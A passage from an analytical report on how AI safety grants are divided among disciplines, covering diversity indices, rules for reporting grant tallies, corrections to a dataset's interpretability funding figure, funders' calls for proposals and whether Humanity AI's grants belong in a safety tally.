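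The Rao-Stirling index deals with this by taking account of how different the categories are. It gives each pair of fields a distance dᵢⱼ, from 0 for identical fields to 1 for completely different ones, and adds up

D = Σ dᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ

over all pairs of different fields, counting each pair in both orders. (Some analysts count each pair once, which halves the result.) D is the average distance between two dollars drawn at random. If every distance is 1, D is simply 1 − H.

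Suppose the distance is 0.8 between any two disciplines and 0.1 between any two computer science agendas. Before the division, D is 0.8 × 0.335, or 0.268. Dividing computer science into four adds 0.1 × 0.48, which raises D to 0.316. The formula 1 / (1 − D) converts these to effective numbers that can be compared with N:

| | Computer science as one category | Computer science as four agendas |
|---|---|---|
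| N, from the Herfindahl index | 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 1 / (1 − D), from the Rao-Stirling index | 1.4 | 1.5 |

The Rao-Stirling index is much less sensitive to the list of categories, but it needs distances between them that someone has to choose or estimate. Analysts often estimate these from citations, treating two fields as close if their papers cite much the same literature. This is harder for new agendas, whose literature is small and partly published outside journals. If the distance between the computer science agendas were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the effective number after the division would be 2.0, not 1.5.

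Neither index shows which field has the largest share. A portfolio that is 80 per cent law, 15 per cent philosophy and 5 per cent computer science has the same H as the one above. For a funder deciding what to support next, the list of shares is more useful than either index.

### Rules a tally should report

A note on Giving Compass, a website for donors, describes in a few sentences what a set of figures on American foundations covers. The figures include grants of at least $10,000 from 1,000 funders, which together account for about half of all foundation giving. The note also lists what the data exclude, such as grants to individuals, and states that the regional figures count some grants more than once. For AI safety, excluding grants to individuals would by itself remove many of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, so readers would need to know about that exclusion.

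To let someone else repeat a tally of AI safety grants, an analyst should report:

- the funders, the period, the source of the records and the date of the download;
- whether the labels are disciplines, research agendas, cause areas or activities, with the codebook;
- whether one unit is a database entry, a grant or a recipient, and any minimum size;
- whether the year is that of the award, the payment or the work, and how the tally treats grants that last several years;
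- the exchange rates, and whether promised matching money counts (for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Open Philanthropy converted the grant at about $1.28 to the pound and the possible match at about $1.33);
- how much of the total is general support, field-building, advocacy or regranted money, and which of these the shares include;
- how the tally divides grants with several labels, and whether the shares add up to 100 per cent;
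- the shares by money and by number, and the shares by money without the largest grant;
- for a diversity index, the full list of categories and any distances between them.

Publishing the coded rows, with each grant's amount, period and label, is even better. A reader who disagrees with a rule can then change it and recalculate the shares.

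## Shares for machine learning, governance, philosophy and other fields

No public tally of AI safety grants follows all of these rules, and none appears to sort grants by academic discipline. The best available figures cover research agendas and broad types of work, which allow a rough comparison of technical research with governance. For philosophy, economics, law, psychology and mathematics, the only evidence comes from individual grants that name the subject or the researcher.

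### A dataset of events and grants

The broadest figures come from a history of the field that one analyst compiled in 2026. Its dataset has 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including the founding of organisations, landmark papers and 79 grants worth $763.6 million. The analyst sorted the events into 18 "directions", most of which are research agendas.

| Direction | Amount | Share of the money |
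|---|---|---|
| Field-building | $326.1 million | 43% |
| Evaluations | $96.7 million | 13% |
| Interpretability | $1.0 million | 0.1% |
| All other directions | $256.2 million | 34% |
| No single direction | $83.6 million | 11% |

The analyst defines field-building broadly. The category includes the British government's taskforce on AI models, which had £100 million (about $125 million at the dataset's exchange rate) and became the AI Security Institute. But the institute also does its own research, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the institute's technical staff at more than 100. Counting the £100 million as research would reduce field-building from 43 to 26 per cent of the money.

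Governments supplied $339.0 million of the total, or 44 per cent, so the dataset doesn't describe a philanthropic portfolio. Some of the government entries are announced budgets rather than payments. Excluding governments makes the share for evaluations much smaller, because most of the evaluations money is for the Canadian, Australian, American and European bodies that test AI models. Philanthropies and companies provided $20.7 million for evaluations, or 5 per cent of their $424.6 million.

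Even the philanthropic data is far from complete. The dataset itemises $176.8 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, but the funder's annual totals add up to $304.5 million. The breakdown by direction therefore omits at least $128 million from the largest funder.

The analyst also reports that "foundations and strategy" fell from 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 to 6 per cent in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60 per cent. The dataset has only nine events for the early period, six of them in foundations and strategy. For 2024 to mid-2026 it has 82 events apart from grants, about five of them in that category. The number of foundational events hardly changed, and their share fell because the analyst recorded many more events of other kinds.

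Some of that growth is real, but the analyst warns that event counts reflect how much they collected rather than how much happened, because they searched the recent years in much more detail than the early ones. The category is also a poor proxy for philosophy. It covers broad reasoning about global risks, agent foundations, forecasting and the study of how AI systems could learn human values, and some of this work was done by mathematicians and computer scientists.

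### Checking the figure for interpretability

The $1.04 million figure for interpretability is much too low. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy made a single grant of more than twice that amount to EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory. The grant was for Nora Belrose to study interpretability for four years and hire other researchers.

Open Philanthropy made at least six more grants for interpretability. Two went to Northeastern University (Open Philanthropy, *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* and *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*). One supported a Harvard team that studies whether language models form an internal picture of their users, and another funded Neel Nanda's independent research. The other two went to the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Open Philanthropy, *Practical AI Alignment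 and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work*) and FAR.AI (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research*).

| Recipient | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | $2,642,273 | 4 years |
| Northeastern University (David Bau), 2024 | $1,095,017 | 2 years |
| Harvard University (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | 2 years |
| Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | $737,000 | 2 years |
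| Northeastern University, 2023 | $116,072 | Not stated |
| FAR.AI (Alex Tamkin) | $100,000 | Not stated |
| Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Not stated |
| Total | $5,760,362 | |

The total is five and a half times the dataset's figure, although part of Geiger's grant is for course materials and mentoring. The total is still a minimum, since the table omits an earlier grant to Northeastern, from November 2022.

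The error affects one of the analyst's main conclusions, that scientific interest in interpretability is about 37 times what would be expected from its funding. The analyst measured interest by counting arXiv papers, then compared interpretability's papers per dollar with the average for all directions. Correcting the funding from $1.04 million to $5.76 million lowers the ratio to about 7. Even that may be wrong, because a similar search would probably find missing grants for other directions. A set of 79 grants is very small for a field in which Trace lists more than 4,900.

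The analyst also keeps investment separate from grants, because investors expect a return. That is right for a tally of philanthropy, but any claim that interpretability lacks money has to account for investment too. Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in one round, nearly nine times the total in the table. More grants are also expected. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists a Schmidt Sciences call, with a deadline in May 2026, that offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for detecting and steering deceptive behaviour in language models.

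### Technical research and governance

Estimates of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding in 2024 range from about $12 million to $168 million. The lowest figure covers grants for technical alignment and oversight, and comes from *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* in Transformer, a publication that Open Philanthropy mainly funds. Tom Barnes's total for technical grants was $28 million, and the 2026 dataset quotes the funder's own figure of about $50 million. The highest figure, which the funder gave later under its new name, Coefficient Giving, also covers security and field-building. These totals differ mainly in what they include, and none separates machine learning from mathematics or any other discipline.

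The best figures for comparing technical work with governance are from 2023, when the dataset records $24.6 million for technical safety (57 per cent of the combined $43.0 million) and $18.4 million for governance (43 per cent). They probably cover only Open Philanthropy, because their total is close to the dataset's figure of about $46 million for that funder's AI safety spending that year. They are weak evidence about other funders or about the much larger sums of 2025 and 2026.

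The analyst also finds that governance money grew 46-fold in five years, from $0.4 million in 2018. Starting from 2018 exaggerates the growth. In early 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million over five years to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* puts the funder's total giving on AI risk up to then at just over $110 million, so this grant was about half of that.

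Spreading the $55 million evenly would add $11 million to each year from 2019 to 2023. If the dataset's 2023 figure doesn't already include an instalment, governance funding would then be about $29 million in 2023, less than three times its 2019 level. Governance funding grew, but it was already large before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Other measures give very different shares for governance. Governance accounts for 26 of the dataset's 82 non-grant events since 2024 (32 per cent), many of them summits and laws that no safety funder paid for. Technical governance and policy make up only 1.3 per cent of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?*. Averaging the three figures would make no sense because they count different things, and only the 43 per cent measures grants.

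### Named grants in smaller disciplines

One fairly large grant mentions philosophy by name. In February 2023, Open Philanthropy gave $1,433,000 to the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, mainly for a fellowship for philosophers. The money also paid for a workshop on robustness and for competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*, so not all of it went to philosophy. The people listed in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* include philosophers from Yale, Princeton and Duke, and several computer scientists.

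Three more grants are much smaller. Open Philanthropy's *University of Illinois AI Alignment Research* describes an $80,000 grant for the philosopher Ben Levinstein. The description mentions only "AI alignment", so a coder who didn't look Levinstein up would probably assign the grant to computer science. Open Philanthropy gave another $58,141 for Levinstein to develop a course on topics in computer science and philosophy. Open Philanthropy's *University of Washington — Philosophy of AI Course Development* describes the third grant, for $15,524.

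The four grants total $1.59 million. By comparison, a single programme for machine learning students received $7.47 million for its classes of 2019 to 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Funding for the 2019 class supported eight doctoral researchers for five years, at about $290,000 each (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*).

The other disciplines have even fewer grants that name them:

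| Discipline | Grants | Amount | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Some of it may be field-building |
| Philosophy | The four grants above | $1.59 million | Includes a workshop and prizes |
| Psychology | Tobias Gerstenberg and Dorsa Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | Shared with computer science |
| Law | Two organisations with "legal" in their names | $251,000 | May include advocacy |
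| Economics | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | At least £50,000 | Exact amount not stated |

The figure for economics is low because it is based on the smallest grant that the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded. The largest grant was £1 million, and if the 60 projects shared the whole £27 million, the average was £450,000. The real amount for Bergemann and Morris is therefore probably several times the figure in the table.

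These amounts are rough lower bounds on the funding for grants involving each discipline. They can't be used to rank the disciplines, since one more grant could reverse the order of any two in the lower half of the table. But the gap between these disciplines and computer science is too large for a few missing grants to explain. The award of more than $70 million to Redwood Research is over five times the table's total.

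Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving totals about $336 million, according to one estimate last updated in January 2025. Grants that are easy to recognise as philosophy account for $1.59 million, or about 0.5 per cent. Philosophy's real share could be several times higher, because the total also includes grants for general support and large research centres, some of which employ philosophers.

Reclassifying a single grant could change the totals substantially. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions* describes $939,263 for doctoral positions at an Oxford institute founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Counting it as philosophy would raise that discipline's total by 59 per cent, but the institute was multidisciplinary and the grant doesn't specify the students' fields.

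Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* describes three grants totalling $1,686,290 for academics who study parallels between natural and artificial intelligence. The fellows could be psychologists, biologists, economists or philosophers, and if they were all psychologists, psychology's total would more than quadruple. Open Philanthropy filed the Oxford and PIBBSS grants under capacity building, so a search of its AI grants would miss both.

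Some philosophy funding probably goes through grants that safety tallies cover poorly. According to Manifund, Longview Philanthropy has a Digital Minds Fund and Macroscopic supports work on AI welfare. Both subjects depend on questions about consciousness and moral status, which philosophers study. EA Funds will also consider digital sentience grants through its new Transformative AI Fund, but expects these and grants for "flourishing futures" to be a small minority.

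Philosophers also get AI money from funders outside the safety field. Weinberg's *Two Substantial AI-Related Grants for Northeastern University Philosophers* reports a $400,000 grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation to Katie Creel and John Basl, partly to train graduate students in AI and data ethics. If AI ethics counted as safety, that grant would add 25 per cent to philosophy's total. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 New Cosmos Grantees* includes projects from an Oxford seminar on philosophy and AI, but the institute says its programme supports human autonomy and truth-seeking.

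### What funders ask for

Calls for proposals show which disciplines funders hope to attract. In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. All eight involve testing language models, changing their training or examining their internal workings. It set a high bar for three other areas and advised applicants who could work on something else to avoid them: more transparent model designs, conceptual research on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Philosophers would fit best under conceptual research, so the call discouraged the applications they were most likely to submit.

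Open Philanthropy explained that the areas on the list leaned towards subjects its grant evaluators knew, and didn't present the list as a ranking of what matters most. This explanation for the tilt towards computer science differs from the argument that machine learning research is the best way to reduce the risk. If a funder employs mostly machine learning specialists, it may fund little philosophy or economics because nobody on the staff feels able to judge the proposals. Hiring different evaluators could then change the portfolio even if the funder's view of AI stayed the same.

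Coefficient Giving's governance call, *Request for Proposals*, lists law as one of six subject areas, with topics including liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI policies. The call closed in January 2026, and the page doesn't show the amount awarded in any area.

Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* traces the $615,000 cryptography grant to a call for work on the responsible governance of AI, so the call's total wouldn't measure governance research as a discipline. Coefficient, the largest funder, usually prefers to start with $200,000 to $2 million a year and suggests that smaller projects look for money elsewhere first. A law professor who needs only a summer's salary would therefore be less likely to appear in its records than a think tank with a staff of lawyers.

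The Alignment Project went much further in naming disciplines. UK AISI argued in the official call text, *The Alignment Project*, that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". Its *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has separate sections for information theory and cryptography, computational complexity theory, and economic theory and game theory, among others. The institute chose areas that it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, it asks for ways to design incentives so that AI agents acting strategically behave as people want.

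The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It reports that the winners' fields include mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, which suggests that naming disciplines in an invitation can attract researchers from them. But the project was also unusual in offering computing power and advice from the institute's own researchers, which may have helped people new to the subject.

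The institute published a list of the winners, so an analyst could count projects by discipline. Estimating each discipline's share of the money would be harder because the grants vary so much in size. If six of the 60 projects were in economics, they would be 10 per cent of the projects but could have received from 1 to 22 per cent of the £27 million. The money, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, came from governments and companies as well as philanthropies.

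When the institute announced the awards, it promised another round in the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

Other calls describe problems and let applicants choose the discipline. Foresight Institute's *II. Coordination and accountability* covers how people and AI agents can cooperate, how people can stay in control, and how incentives can help. Economists, lawyers and computer scientists could all apply. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, to protect systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport from risks that AI creates.

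Coefficient's newest call would add economics and public health, but it isn't clear that it belongs in a safety portfolio. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes $10 million to $30 million for work on health and wellbeing as AI advances, especially in poorer countries. The examples in Technion's *Coefficient Giving* (2026) include helping emerging economies cope with labour market disruption and preparing clinical trial systems for new treatments. Even $10 million would be more than all the named grants for philosophy, psychology, law and economics combined.

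### Adding Humanity AI

Humanity AI raises the same question on a larger scale. Its ten founding foundations, which include Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, have promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from their pooled fund. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that is led by the research institute Data & Society and will bring communities together in libraries to discuss AI. The remaining $10 million is for an open call.

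The ten organisations are very different from the usual safety grantees. The Pulitzer Center helps journalists report on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology works on civil rights, and Kinfolk Tech uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. Student Defense is preparing guidance on AI for universities, and TechEquity campaigns to hold the technology industry accountable for its economic effects.

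The effect on a tally depends on whether the analyst counts the grants or the promise. Suppose computer science has 80 per cent of a $1.85 billion portfolio, and that none of Humanity AI's money goes to computer science:

| Money added | Amount | Humanity AI's share | Computer science's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | 80.0% |
| First grants | $8 million | 0.4% | 79.7% |
| First grants and open call | $18 million | 1.0% | 79.2% |
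| One year of the promised $500 million | $100 million | 5.1% | 75.9% |

Counting promised money would be risky, because donors don't always pay what they announce. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million at its launch, but the 2026 dataset lists only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund before FTX collapsed. Some of the pledge was probably for other causes.

Including Humanity AI hardly changes computer science's share, but it matters a lot for small fields. Its $500,000 grant to Kinfolk Tech alone equals almost a third of the total for philosophy. Judging by the short descriptions, the clearest research grants are those to the AI Now Institute, the Council on Foreign Relations, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Partnership on AI, which total $2 million of the $8 million. Most of the rest is for advocacy, journalism, public discussion and practical guidance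 rather than research. A strict tally by discipline would therefore put more of Humanity AI's money in the "no discipline" row than in the humanities.

If AI safety covers serious harm from accidents and misuse, it is hard to see why a tally of safety grants should exclude work on harm to workers or civil rights simply because that harm isn't catastrophic. The British government already uses the word "safety" for the resilience of hospitals and financial markets. Leaving out funders who care about workers and civil rights also makes the tally more likely to find little except computer science, since those funders support people who study the harms in other ways. *Whose Safety?* makes a similar complaint about research papers.

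The case against including these grants is that the foundations don't call them safety funding, and many safety funders wouldn't support them. Coefficient's governance call excludes work that is unlikely to matter much for global catastrophic risks. Adding grants from funders with other aims doesn't help show whether funders worried about such risks neglect philosophy or law. It could even hide any neglect, because a grant to train journalists would make the combined portfolio look more varied without any change in what the safety funders chose.

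An analyst who includes Humanity AI should also include similar funders, such as the Sloan Foundation and the European AI & Society Fund, because adding only the best-known coalition would make the result depend on publicity. The European AI & Society Fund's *Who’s funding AI & Society work in Europe?* describes a pool of money from 14 foundations that supports 30 organisations, but gives no shares by field.

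The objection about aims is the stronger one for a study of how safety funders choose what to fund, so Humanity AI should stay out of the main total and have its own row. A study of all philanthropic work on AI's harms should clearly include it. Coders could also judge each grant separately. For example, they could include the Council on Foreign Relations grant, which funds policy analysis of the kind safety funders often support, but exclude the Kinfolk Tech grant.
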